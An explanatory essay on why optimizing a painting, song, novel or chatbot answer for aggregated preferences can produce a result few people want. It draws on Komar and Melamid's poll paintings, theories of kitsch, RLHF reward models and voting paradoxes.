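# Why optimizing an artifact for aggregated preferences can yield something nobody wants

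## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

People who make one thing for many people often ask them what they like, combine the replies and design the thing to match. Manufacturers do this with products, and AI companies do it with their chatbots' answers. Asking helps because people know their own tastes better than anyone else does, and a maker who asks is less likely to mistake a private taste for a common one. But sometimes few or none of the people who answered would choose the result, even when everyone answered honestly and the maker followed the answers exactly.

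A much-discussed example is *America's Most Wanted*, which the émigré Russian artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid painted to match the results of a 1993 poll of American taste. The philosopher and critic Arthur Danto, quoted in The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*, could not imagine anyone really wanting it as a painting.

The same puzzle comes up for any *artifact*, meaning anything made for others to use or enjoy, such as a picture, a song, a kettle or a paragraph from a chatbot.

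### What "nobody wants it" can mean

Danto's complaint is easy to nod along to and surprisingly hard to pin down. It could mean at least three things.

In the mildest sense, the artifact is *nobody's first choice*, meaning that no one ranks it first among the available options. An office orders plain cheese pizza, though everyone there has a different favorite topping, and they still eat all of it. Plenty of successful things are nobody's first choice, so this is a weak criticism.

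It is far worse for an artifact to be *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that there is another available option everyone prefers. For example, a couple who can't agree on beach or mountains might book a hotel in a drab town halfway between, even though both would prefer the beach to the town.

An artifact is *unacceptable* to a person who would rather have nothing than have it. For example, if half a family drinks coffee hot and the other half drinks it iced, lukewarm coffee is unacceptable to all of them when each would pour it out rather than drink it.

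These overlap less than one might expect. A Pareto-dominated artifact can't be anyone's first choice, since everyone likes something else better, but the cheese pizza shows that the reverse doesn't follow. Acceptability turns on a different comparison, with going without. If every dish on a menu is bad, one of them may be the whole table's favorite and still be worse than skipping dinner. (If "nothing" counts as one of the options, then an artifact that everyone finds unacceptable is also Pareto-dominated, by nothing.)

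They also require different evidence. To show that an artifact is nobody's first choice, a researcher needs each person's favorite from the same set of options, and a single person who sincerely likes the artifact best disproves the claim. To show Pareto dominance, everyone has to prefer the same particular rival to the artifact. That is nearly impossible in a large population, so researchers usually have only a lopsided majority, which is a weaker finding and shouldn't be called Pareto dominance. To show that an artifact is unacceptable, researchers have to give people a real chance to refuse it, for example by asking whether they would hang it at home if it were free. A rating of three out of ten isn't enough, because some people would hang something they rated that low.

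Danto's remark reads most naturally as a claim about acceptability. It is also one critic's guess about what other people think, and only those people could confirm it.

### Kitsch and incoherence

An artifact made to please a crowd can disappoint because it is kitsch or because its parts don't fit together. These are different problems, but they are easy to confuse because the same picture can have both.

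The philosopher Tomas Kulka gives a usable definition of kitsch in *Kitsch and Art* (1996). He sets three conditions. The subject must carry stock emotions that set off an unreflective response. The viewer must recognize the subject at once and without effort. The treatment must not substantially enrich what the viewer already associates with the subject. Kulka reaches these conditions by imagining a painter friend who needs advice on producing a commercially successful piece of kitsch. *Kitsch and Its Object (T. Kulka) I* (2012) reproduces the passage, in which the suggested subjects include kittens, sad clowns, crying children and deer grazing in a forest clearing. A painting of a washing machine would not be kitsch, however badly the friend painted it.

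The washing machine fails the emotional condition. The psychologists Ortlieb and Carbon (2019), in *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art*, offer paintings that fail the others. Picasso's *The Kiss* of 1928 has a warm enough subject, but the lovers look like a heap of perforated stone slabs, so nobody recognizes them at a glance. The lovers in Magritte's *The Lovers*, from the same year, are easy to recognize, but they have veils over their faces, and the viewer stops to wonder why. Ortlieb and Carbon would also limit kitsch to subjects with a *positive* emotional charge, which doesn't quite fit the clowns and weeping children on Kulka's list. But they rightly note that the third condition depends partly on the viewer's experience, since a garden gnome enriches the associations of a child who has never seen one and becomes kitsch only with familiarity.

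The critic Clement Greenberg made "kitsch" famous as a term of abuse in his 1939 Partisan Review essay *Avant-Garde and Kitsch*. He wrote that kitsch "operates by formulas" and deals in "faked sensations", and complained that the Russian realist Ilya Repin predigests art for spectators, sparing them the effort that Picasso demands. Greenberg was attacking a whole commercial culture more than defining a word, and he later gave the definition up, according to a headnote in a reprint of the essay. Kulka also thinks kitsch is aesthetically worthless, but his conditions at least let two people who disagree about a picture say where they disagree.

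Even so, people want kitsch. *The Antinomy of Kitsch* (Schmalzried, 2024) defines it by its function, which is to let a large group of people enjoy their own emotions. It adds that many of them know exactly what they are enjoying, as talk of "guilty pleasures" suggests. If makers follow a poll and end up with kitsch, the poll has arguably worked, because people want the result even if something is wrong with it.

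An artifact can also fail through *incoherence*, when its parts, or the parts of its specification, do not fit together even though each was popular. Ice cream and roast beef, for example, would both do well in a survey of favorite foods but do not go together. *This is Not a Book*, ARTMargins' review of the book that Komar and Melamid made from the project, criticizes *America's Most Wanted* for including an extra amount of everything people want without connecting the elements.

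One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether changing a detail would make the work better or worse. *From Tomas Kulka on Kitsch and Art* (Avital and Dolanská, 2019) explains that Kulka measures a work's unity by counting the possible alterations that would damage it and subtracting those that would improve it. A great painting scores high because almost any change would damage it. Kitsch scores zero because no change makes it better or worse; a kitten could just as well tilt its head the other way. An incoherent work should score below zero, because removing any of many details would improve it. Kulka did not intend this as a mechanical way to grade pictures, and Avital and Dolanská object that the count only works if everyone agrees on what the picture basically is, which fails for images people can see in two ways, such as the duck-rabbit drawing. The idea is still useful for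 thinking about *America's Most Wanted*. The deer by the lake are on Kulka's list of kitsch subjects, while George Washington, who stands near them among modern vacationers, is the incoherent part. Painting him out might well improve the picture, but would still leave it kitsch.

### Preferences, features, ideal points and aggregation

A *preference* is a comparison. Someone prefers A to B if they would take A when offered both. This doesn't specify how much they prefer A or whether they like either option.

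A *feature* is a property of the artifact that its maker can set, such as its size, main color or subject. In a *feature poll*, people answer questions about features one at a time and never see a whole artifact.

A person's *ideal point* is the version of the artifact they like best, represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature that varies. If only size varies, the ideal point is a position on a line. If size and brightness both vary, it is a position on a plane. In the simplest model, people like an artifact less the further it is from their ideal point.

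Real tastes can be hard to place on sliders. Komar and Melamid held public forums after they finished the painting, and The Irish Times' *All in the best possible taste* reports what some people there said they would have liked instead. A vet called Bob wanted Yankee Stadium at night, with 30,000 fans and Mickey Mantle at bat. Maya, a first-grader, wanted herself and Diana playing in a big field with flowers. Each is somebody's favorite picture, and so loosely an ideal point, but no slider runs from one to the other, and it is hard to say what would lie halfway. These answers are also modest evidence that the poll's painting was not everyone's first choice, though they don't show that Bob would have refused it.

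*Aggregation* is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one result. Different rules can give different results. Suppose five people share an office and want the thermostat at 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26 degrees. The most common answer is 18, the middle answer is 19, and the mean is 21. All three are valid summaries of the same replies, but none of the five people asked for 21.

According to ARTMargins, Komar raised a version of this worry at a discussion in Ithaca. He asked whether, if he ate a whole chicken and Melamid ate none, the statistics would show that each had eaten half. A statistics professor replied that the method dealt with chicken consumption in general, not individual eating habits. That is a fair answer for someone ordering chicken in bulk, but the average doesn't show that Melamid ate nothing.

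Melamid had a more favorable view of averages, at least when talking about art. Dia Center for the Arts' *Director's Introduction to The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web* quotes Melamid comparing the project to the work of ancient Greek sculptors, who, by this account, measured the most beautiful men and women and took the average as their ideal. Whether an average is a good target seems to depend on what one averages.

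### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI developers face the same problem when they decide how a chatbot should answer. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text, which is not the same as being helpful. Nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones for every possible request, so developers show raters two or more answers to the same request and have them pick one or rank them. Then they train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. The reward model gives any answer a single score, including answers no rater has seen. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This procedure is called *reinforcement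 learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, because "reinforcement learning" is the general name for training a program by reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF's central move as replacing hand-written reward rules with a learned model of preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the effect by comparing how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model trained only to continue text outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The model that also went through RLHF and related training outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

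There is also good evidence that people want the result. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, using 40 contractors to write sample answers and compare the model's outputs. Raters preferred the new model's answers to the original's about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of a smaller version of the new model, which had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the original. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred the new model's answers at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

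These results show, by a wide margin, that the old model did not Pareto-dominate the new one. They can't show that the new answers were anyone's ideal, since the raters only chose among the answers in front of them. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model mostly serves the preferences of their own raters and researchers, not "human values" in some wider sense.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Much of the recent progress on mathematics and code comes from rewards that a computer can check, while Lambert says RLHF mainly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People differ on these matters of taste, and there is no answer key to check against. Lambert also calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning that developers measure it in place of what they care about.

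### The order of the work

Paintings and chatbots based on people's preferences are made in roughly the same order. Someone *asks* people what they like, either feature by feature or by showing them whole things, then *combines* the winning answers into one specification and *averages* any answers that lie on a scale into a single target. AI developers then build a *scorer*, the reward model, so they can score new candidates without asking people again, and *optimize* the output by pushing it toward whatever scores highest. Few projects include every step. Komar and Melamid had no scorer, and chatbot developers mostly ask about whole answers and leave the combining and averaging to the reward model. The last step is to *test* the finished artifact on the people it was for, to find out whether they would choose it, whether they would all prefer another available option, and whether they would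 take it at all.

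## Asking people what they like, one feature at a time

A feature poll takes far less work than showing people finished things. Ten questions with three answers each take a few minutes on the telephone, and the answers can describe 59,049 different pictures, more than any artist could paint or any respondent could look at. People can also ask for a combination that nobody has made yet, but they have to answer without seeing it.

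Three art projects applied this method literally, first to paintings, then to songs and most recently to novels. Each time, the makers polled the public, then built a "most wanted" work from the winning answers and an unwanted one from the losing answers. The results are funny. What people answered and how the makers used those answers are worth examining in detail, though the projects don't prove that design by poll fails.

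### The American poll and its painting

The poll behind *America's Most Wanted* was a serious survey. According to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, the Boston firm Marttila & Kiley interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone between December 10 and 21, 1993. The firm drew households at random from the 48 contiguous states, including those with unlisted numbers, and a typical interview took 24 minutes. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the project cost $40,000. A random sample of that size gives percentages that are usually within about three points of the true figure, so sampling error can't explain much of what followed.

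Melamid wanted interviewers to use the word "art" as little as possible because it scares people who think they know nothing about art, so they also asked about ordinary objects. Dia Center for the Arts' *List of USA Survey Results* records that 59 percent of respondents called appearance very important when buying a new car, compared with 19 percent for underwear.

Some preferences about pictures were nearly unanimous, while others won narrowly. Outdoor scenes beat indoor ones by 88 percent to 5. Blue was the favorite color of 44 percent, compared with 12 percent for green. Among outdoor scenes, 49 percent liked lakes, rivers and oceans best. Fall was the most popular season, with 33 percent to spring's 26. Vibrant shades beat pale ones by 36 percent to 32, so another sample might have reversed the result.

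Komar and Melamid then had to turn these numbers into a picture. An exhibition text from the University Art Museum describes a simple rule: they used the elements with the most votes and gave each an area in proportion to its percentage. Blue water and sky do cover a little over 40 percent of the canvas. But the rule can't have been literal, because green forest and other trees fill 34 percent, a wild animal 3 percent and a historical figure 6 percent, and none of these matches a share in the poll. (Wild animals, for instance, beat domestic ones by 51 percent to 27.)

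The artists also chose which animal and which figure. Interviewers had offered lions, giraffes and deer as examples of wild animals. The artists painted deer, but they added a hippopotamus, which nobody had mentioned. The examples of historical figures were Lincoln and Jesus, and the artists painted George Washington. When interviewers asked whether a painting should be busy, with lots of people or objects, or as simple as possible, 71 percent chose simple and 17 percent busy. A lake with deer, a hippopotamus, three modern vacationers and Washington is hard to call simple, so on this point the absurdity came from ignoring the poll.

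Even the best-known number from the project is probably wrong. The Irish Times and ARTMargins both report that 67 percent of respondents wanted a painting the size of a dishwasher. But the published list first gives 41 percent for larger paintings and 34 percent for smaller ones, then specific sizes in two groups. One group includes the dishwasher, a refrigerator and a full wall, and the other includes a 19-inch television, a magazine and a paperback. This layout suggests that interviewers offered the dishwasher only to people who had already said "larger". If so, 67 percent of that 41 percent chose it, or about 27 percent of the sample, and about 23 percent chose the television.

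### How many people asked for this picture?

Suppose we take eleven of the winning answers and ask how many people gave all of them. The shares are 44 percent for blue, 88 for outdoors, 49 for water scenes, 33 for fall, 51 for wild animals, 60 for realistic pictures, 66 for soft curves, 49 for a festive mood, 68 for fully clothed figures, 48 for a group of people and 53 for visible brushstrokes. If each answer were independent of the others, the share of people giving all eleven would be the product:

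0.44 × 0.88 × 0.49 × 0.33 × 0.51 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.49 × 0.68 × 0.48 × 0.53 ≈ 0.00107

That is about one respondent in the 1,001.

Real answers are not independent. People who like lakes presumably like outdoor scenes too, and such correlations usually raise the share of people who chose every feature in the recipe. From the totals alone, that share could be anywhere from zero to 33 percent, the percentage who chose fall. Only the individual questionnaires could narrow the range. But however strongly the answers are correlated, two-thirds or more of respondents gave at least one answer that differs from the recipe.

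Someone who gave ten of the eleven winning answers but prefers spring to fall might still be delighted with the picture, so we can't conclude that 1,000 people out of 1,001 didn't want it. A fairer measure is the average number of winning answers each respondent gave. Adding the shares instead of multiplying them gives this average, 6.09, whether or not the answers are independent. No other combination scores higher, since swapping any winning answer for a losing one lowers the total. So if every match counted equally and nothing else mattered, this recipe would be the best single picture for these people. That is an argument for the method, but it assumes that combining popular features produces a popular picture.

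Two of the eleven answers are in tension. Sixty percent agreed that the more a painting resembles a photograph, the better, while 53 percent preferred visible brushstrokes to a smooth, photograph-like surface. These add up to 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since a painting can look lifelike from across the room and show its brushwork up close. But Melamid told The Nation that painting the picture was the hardest assignment he ever had and that he repainted it "hundreds of times". He complained specifically about the brushstrokes.

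### The songs

Dave Soldier, a composer and neuroscientist, repeated the experiment with music. About 500 visitors to the Dia Center's website answered his questionnaire in spring 1996. He and the lyricist Nina Mankin used the results to write two songs, which were released in 1997. Komar, Melamid and Soldier's *The People's Choice Music* lists what people wanted: three to ten instruments, low male and female voices in a rock or R&B style, a love story, and moderate length, tempo and pitch range. *The Most Wanted Song* has all of these features. It lasts five minutes and includes guitar and saxophone solos and a last chorus half a step higher. *The Most Unwanted Song* lasts 22 minutes. An operatic soprano raps about cowboys, the band includes bagpipes, accordion and tuba, and a children's choir sings about holidays and shopping at Walmart.

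According to the notes to the recording, 72 percent of listeners, plus or minus 12, will "unavoidably and uncontrollably" like the wanted song. The figure is Soldier's forecast from the questionnaire, not a test result. He assumed that preferences for each factor follow a bell curve and that the sample represents the wider population. He also applied the figure to any combination of the popular qualities, "even to the point of sensory overload and stylistic discohesion". He made no deduction for clashes between features, which a feature poll can't detect.

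Fewer than 200 people in the world were forecast to enjoy the unwanted song. Soldier explains that this holds only if there is no covariance, so that someone who hates bagpipes is no more likely than anyone else to hate elevator music. The calculation for the painting used the same independence assumption, which can produce almost any tiny number. If 18 percent of people enjoyed each of ten independent features, about 200 people in a world of nearly six billion would enjoy all ten.

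The unwanted song became the more popular of the two. Michael Colton of The Washington Post found the wanted song clichéd and boring, and the unwanted song hilarious. Eliot Van Buskirk of Wired thought the wanted song was harder to sit through. Stewart Mason of AllMusic also preferred the unwanted song, but thought the wanted one could have been a hit.

It seems safe to say that more than 200 people have enjoyed *The Most Unwanted Song*. The 72 percent forecast is harder to judge, because music critics hear a great many love duets with saxophone solos, and people who seek out a 22-minute prank are not a representative sample of the public. Those people also enjoy the prank as a joke, while the questionnaire was about music people want to listen to, preferably at home. Someone can laugh at a rapping soprano once without wanting to hear her regularly.

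### The novels

The most recent project is the best documented in one respect, because Tom Comitta has explained how the poll became a plot. Comitta's *What Do Americans Really Want to Read?* describes a survey in which 1,045 Americans answered 76 questions over two days in December 2021. The survey designer Katherine Cornwall helped write the questions and tallied the results. Comitta used the results to write two novels, published together in 2025 as *People's Choice Literature*.

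The most common preferences were for a realistic style (74 percent), the past tense (67 percent), and three to five main characters (60 percent). Only 20 percent wanted a thriller or mystery, the most popular genre.

The most wanted way for the main characters to spend their time was "falling in or out of love", yet the most unwanted genre was romance. Comitta calls this contradiction glaring and suggests that people look down on romance because they see it as women's literature. That may be part of the explanation, but respondents needn't have contradicted themselves. Love won its question with 19 percent, and 37 percent rejected romance, so the two groups could be entirely different people. Someone who gave both answers might like a love story inside a thriller. The results look contradictory when we treat the winning answers as the opinions of a single, imaginary "American reader".

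The unwanted novel has a similar problem. Comitta built it from the answers with the fewest votes, but on questions with two options, the losing answer can still have a lot of support. The book has short descriptions and main characters with bad morals, which each got 46 percent of the vote, and an unresolved ending, which got 41 percent.

The poll also left most of the writing undecided. Readers wanted characters who fall in love, commit murder, write and lead people spiritually, and they wanted the book to include technology and working-class people. Comitta turned this into the story of Alix Finn, a lovesick woman from a working-class background caught in a criminal conspiracy in Silicon Valley, but says another author might have distributed these traits differently. Even with about a hundred more data points from *The Bestseller Code*, a computer analysis of bestselling novels, Comitta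 didn't have enough guidance to fill a book, and so read dozens of blockbuster thrillers and took online courses by Dan Brown and James Patterson.

For the unwanted novel, Comitta drew on an open question about what people would have their favorite author write just for them if they had unlimited resources. Most named a genre, but some made more specific requests, such as a history of Frank Sinatra, cats taking over the world, or a mystery set in imperial Rome under Marcus Aurelius. Because each of these requests came from a single person, or 0.1 percent of the sample, Comitta put a selection of them in the *unwanted* book. This was consistent with the project's rules, but it meant that the unwanted novel included some of what people had asked for when they could have anything.

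Kirkus Reviews (2025) found the wanted novel generic, which it took to be the point, but also wrote that the story "still has plenty of momentum". That is a decent review for a thriller, so a work can follow a poll closely without being a disaster.

### Who answers, and what they hear

Besides running the telephone poll, Komar and Melamid asked Americans and others about paintings in a web questionnaire, which 3,001 people chose to complete. Dia Center for the Arts' *Web Survey Results* shows that these people had quite different tastes from the telephone respondents.

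| | Telephone sample, US | Web volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer "different-looking" pictures to realistic ones | 30% | 82% |
| Like city scenes best among outdoor scenes | 3% | 35% |
| Prefer a serious mood to a festive one | 37% | 59% |
| Prefer nude figures | 3% | 33% |
| Name blue as their favorite color | 44% | 27% |
| Prefer outdoor scenes to indoor ones | 88% | 32% |
| Visit art museums more than twice a year | 19% | 75% |
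| Have a college degree | 29% | 72% |

Blue was again the favorite color, but a painting based on the web answers would look more like a somber, distorted city than a lake with deer. The main reason is surely that people who found an art center's website in the mid-1990s and filled in a long form about paintings were not representative of the wider public.

The form of the question changed too, which makes the results harder to compare. On the web, people choosing between outdoor and indoor scenes could pick "both", and 48 percent did. The telephone results list no such option. So the drop from 88 percent to 32 for outdoor scenes reflects many web users declining to choose, and doesn't mean they disliked the outdoors. The figures for nudes may also differ because web users clicked a box rather than telling a stranger on the telephone. When The Nation's interviewers suggested that many people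 who wanted nudes were too scared to say so, Melamid agreed.

Asking people what they would commission if money were no object is more revealing. The interviewers told Melamid that portraits of the respondents themselves, their children and so on got the most votes. Melamid said this was because people want "private relevance" and want to see their girlfriend, family or dog in the picture.

Many people ask for a portrait of their own children, but that answer is useless to someone who has to make one picture for everybody. Two people who give it want different paintings, and probably neither wants the other's. Counting answers works only if the same words describe the same object. "A lake" does this fairly well, but "my daughter" means a different person in each family, so *America's Most Wanted* could never have been a portrait of this kind, even though it was the kind of picture people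 wanted most.

Melamid similarly overlooked that groups can look identical because each one contains the same disagreements. The artists had planned different paintings for Americans in different income groups, but gave up when they saw that blue and landscapes came first in every group. Melamid took this as a sign of "a united society", but if 44 percent of every group prefer blue, 56 percent of every group don't.

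Melamid had expected something stranger. He was disappointed by the results and decided that they were "the fault of the poll, not the people". When he and Komar worked in a studio next to a carpet warehouse in Bayonne, New Jersey, truck drivers and customers used to look in, and one young man offered $1,000 for a picture that Melamid describes as a normal "elite" painting, not kitsch. In the telephone poll, only 8 percent of people said they would consider spending more than $1,000 on a piece of art they really liked. Melamid concluded that people lack examples and words, that asking may not work, and that they may have to be *shown* things. He suggested driving around the country in a van and making art in front of people.

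One offer from one passer-by is weak evidence, but the telephone poll provides some support. Interviewers also asked about specific artists, and 65 percent of respondents viewed Picasso favorably. Since 60 percent had said that paintings should look as much like photographs as possible, at least 25 percent must have held both views. Some of them may have been polite about a famous name. Others may like Picasso but not have thought of him when choosing between "realistic-looking" and "different-looking".

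Kirsten Gill, in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight*, a look back at the project, argues that the format reshapes people's desires to fit a reduced set of terms. A visitor to the project's website had objected early on that the survey would only confirm what its designers already believed. In letters archived by the Dia Center for the Arts, the artists replied that they had expected Americans to have diverse tastes and the poll contradicted them. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging but not to Gill's argument, because a questionnaire can surprise its designers and still leave out what people would most like to have.

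### The blue landscape

Komar and Melamid went on to commission polls in other countries. *The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web*, by the two artists, lists fourteen in all, from Iceland to Kenya. The surveys varied in size and method. Researchers in Denmark completed 505 telephone interviews, according to Dia Center for the Arts' *Denmark's Most Wanted*, and asked about color differently from the American researchers. Researchers in China interviewed 2,462 people in their homes, according to the center's *China's Most Wanted*.

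The resulting paintings look very similar. In nearly every country, the wanted painting is a calm blue landscape, with Mount Kilimanjaro added for Kenya and a water buffalo for China, while the unwanted one is usually abstract. The similarity started an argument about where this taste comes from.

In *The Art Instinct* (2009), the philosopher Denis Dutton explained the shared taste for these landscapes by evolution. He argued that people are born liking the kind of country that was good to live in during the Pleistocene, when our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Danto thought the taste came from people everywhere looking at the same calendars. Dutton replied that calendar makers print these scenes because people already like them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why everyone is an artist* (2009). Christianity Today's *Darwin, Landscape Painting, and Jesus* sets out both positions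 and reports that one of the artists also found the landscape "genetically imprinted on us".

Some independent research supports Dutton. Ellen Dissanayake (1998), in *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste*, summarizes studies in which people preferred natural scenes to built ones, and especially liked open grassland with scattered trees, water and distant views. Such places offered food and shelter and let people see danger coming. She was struck by how well *America's Most Wanted* fits these findings.

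But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the painters supplied much of it. American respondents could choose among forests, water, fields and rural scenes, the city, and houses and buildings, but nobody asked them about scattered trees or distant views. ARTMargins reports that Komar and Melamid's template was an ideal landscape based on the seventeenth-century Italian painter Domenichino. Using the same template for each country would make the paintings look alike even where the survey answers differed.

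The Chinese answers did differ. Respondents preferred domestic animals to wild ones and posed portraits to other pictures of people. They split evenly on which kind of outdoor scene they liked. Most wouldn't name a size, yet The Irish Times describes the resulting painting as wall-sized.

The famous exception is Holland's most wanted painting, a small abstract, and The American Scholar's *The Peacock Problem* points out that Dutton's book leaves it out. But Mic Moroney, in *Holland's most wanted...; and unwanted*, reports that only 43 percent of the Dutch sample voted for pure abstraction, and that the artists "took licence" from this unusually high figure, perhaps for the sake of variety. So neither the Dutch painting nor the others are good evidence about whether taste is universal.

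Either theory can explain why people in very different countries preferred outdoor scenes and blue. The Kenyan answers would help to decide between them only if Kenyans hadn't seen the calendars, and by the 1990s many presumably had. Melamid partly shared Danto's view, since he thought that people know little art and "what they know, they tell us". Familiarity also seems to have shaped people's taste in songs. The wanted song sounded much like the radio hits of its day, and a taste for synthesizers is unlikely to be inherited from the Pleistocene. Both theories can be true, since people may start with a mild liking for lakes, which calendar makers then cater to and strengthen.

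Dissanayake's main objection is that people who like lakes, for whatever reason, won't necessarily like a painting with a lake in it, a point that both sides tend to skip over. Dissanayake calls such features ingredients of art. People respond to how an artist combines and works them, and if liked features were enough, a Playboy centerfold would be the summit of visual art. This seems right, and it means that if we settled the argument between Dutton and Danto, we would know why respondents answered "lakes, rivers, and oceans" but not whether any of them would hang the picture.

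### What the works are evidence of

Danto's essay in *Painting by Numbers*, the project's 1997 book, is titled *Can It Be the Most Wanted Painting Even If Nobody Wants It?* He argued that someone who wants a painting of wild animals, or one of George Washington, doesn't want a painting of Washington with wild animals. He is very likely right about most people. But the artists came up with the combination he objected to, and they had reasons to make it ridiculous.

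Komar and Melamid had made their names by mocking official Soviet art. In *Poll Stars*, Andrew Ross (1995) reads the project as satire of a society run on opinion polls and denies that it was an attempt at populist art. He quotes the artists telling the Daily News that "products, politics, art created from polls is wrong". Komar hoped the paintings would horrify viewers so much that their tastes would change. If the artists set out to show that polls make bad art, the bad picture they painted from a poll is weak evidence that the poll was to blame.

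The artists weren't consistent about this, and Melamid often sounded sincere. He told The Nation that asking the public was "a sincere thing", and that nobody could prove the painting was worse than the work of a fashionable New York artist. Gill also thinks that people who took the project for a cynical joke misunderstood it. But even if the artists were sincere, the poll left them free to choose the animal, the president, the template and the degree of clutter. A different painter could have used the same answers to paint a quiet lake in October with two deer and some people on the shore. That painting would probably have been kitsch, but it might have sold, since Ross found that landscapes like the Russian *Most Wanted* made up most of the popular paintings for sale on the streets of Moscow.

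There also seems to be no controlled test in which the people polled, or a similar sample, chose between the finished works and alternatives. Recorded reactions come mostly from critics, people who wrote letters or attended forums, and public figures. One public figure, a regional army commander, gave the Russian *Most Wanted* a thumbs up when Russian television asked about it.

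## Assembling the winning answers into one thing

The best argument for building from winning answers is that no other combination matches more of the answers people gave. A referendum with several questions works the same way as a feature poll. Officials count each question separately, and the public gets the combination of winning answers. Voting theorists have worked out in some detail when that combination is bad.

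### A combination nobody voted for

Three friends are sharing a pizza. Ana wants mushrooms and pineapple but no anchovies. Ben wants mushrooms and anchovies but no pineapple. Cleo wants pineapple and anchovies but no mushrooms. If they vote on the toppings one at a time, each topping passes by two votes to one, and they get a pizza with all three, which none of them asked for.

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker described this problem in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998). The paradox occurs when the combination of winning answers is the one the fewest voters chose, or ties for the fewest. In one of their examples, thirteen voters choose seven of the eight possible combinations between them. Nobody chooses the eighth, but its answer to every question wins by seven votes to six.

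With four questions, the winning combination can even be the opposite of the most common request. Suppose eleven people vote separately on four pizza toppings. Eight of them want three toppings each, with each of the four left out by two people, and the other three want a plain pizza. Every topping passes by six votes to five, so the pizza gets all four. Nobody wanted that pizza, and the most common request was for a plain one.

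With only two questions and an odd number of voters, someone always gets both answers they wanted, because any two majorities share at least one member. That overlap can be small. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, although only 18 percent of members voted for both. No Republican voted for the budget, and most Democrats voted against NAFTA.

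Brams and colleagues also examined the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. None of them voted with the county's majority on all 28. This is unremarkable, since 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, and more than 99 percent of those combinations were bound to get no votes. The researchers weren't surprised either. For the same reason, it is unremarkable that perhaps one respondent in 1,001 matched the whole recipe for *America's Most Wanted*. The most common ballots were blank on every proposition or "no" on every proposition, at under 2 percent each.

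Three of the propositions, all environmental bonds, make a better test because three yes-or-no questions have only eight combinations. Voters in the county approved two of the bonds and rejected the one in between. Fewer than 6 percent had voted for that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. 26 percent had voted for all three bonds and 25 percent against all three. These two blocs nearly canceled each other out, so people with mixed or incomplete ballots decided each bond.

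The ballots don't show whether that was a bad result, because they record only what each voter wanted most. Someone who wanted all three bonds may have been fairly happy with two, and so may someone who wanted none and had feared three. The paradox shows only that the winning combination is the first choice of nobody, or nearly nobody, which is a weak criticism. Whether the result was worse than that depends on how voters felt about the combinations they didn't choose.

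Brams and colleagues point out that part-by-part voting assumes every mismatch matters equally to a voter, whichever part it concerns and whatever the other parts are. The case for the poll's recipe makes the same assumption. But people often care more about some parts than others, or want different things in one part depending on the rest.

### When one choice depends on another

A person has *separable preferences* if what they want for one feature doesn't depend on the others. Lang's *Voting on combinatorial domains* gives the example of a group choosing one menu for everybody: asparagus risotto or foie gras, then roast chicken or vegetable curry, with white wine or red. Someone who likes red wine with the chicken and white with the curry can't answer "red or white?" without knowing the main course. Danto's complaint about Washington among the wild animals was also about preferences that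 aren't separable.

Without separability, the pizza vote can produce the pizza that everyone likes least. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all think that three toppings make a pizza so soggy that they would rather have any other combination, including plain. If they each vote for the two toppings on their favorite pizza, as before, all three toppings win. Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that majority voting on separate issues can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than every alternative.

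*Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* (Xia, Lang and Ying) describes a less extreme case. Five residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and all four consider building both the worst outcome. The fifth wants both. If each resident votes according to their favorite plan, the pool and the court each pass three to two, and four of the five get the outcome they like least.

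Xia and colleagues argue that real voters are unlikely to have separable preferences, partly because separable rankings are a tiny share of all possible rankings. That small share is weak evidence, because people don't pick their rankings at random, and most possible rankings of pizzas match nobody's preferences. Experiments are needed to find out how much an artifact's features interact.

Hur, Abad-Hernando and colleagues (2025), in *The Beauty of Nature Without People*, provide some evidence for paintings. They had 300 people rate works from a set of 420, with each person scoring 80 of them from 0 to 100 for how much they liked them. These are the average scores for the figurative paintings, adjusted for how familiar the raters found them:

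| People in the painting | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 40.7 |
| One | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Two | 35.8 | 31.8 |
| Three | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| More than three | 37.2 | 32.4 |

An outdoor setting added about 12 points to the score of a painting without people, but only four or five to one with them. Among outdoor paintings of two or more people, those in which one person touched another scored about six points lower than those without touching. Indoors, the difference was too small to be reliable. Outdoor scenes and groups of people both won in the 1993 telephone poll, but paintings that combined them scored in the thirties here. The same landscape with nobody in it might have done much better.

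But these averages are consistent with separable preferences. Outdoor paintings scored higher than indoor ones regardless of how many people they showed, and paintings without people scored higher in both settings. So a feature poll of these raters would have identified the best-liked type, as long as it offered "no people" as an answer. It would have missed only how much adding people lowered the score.

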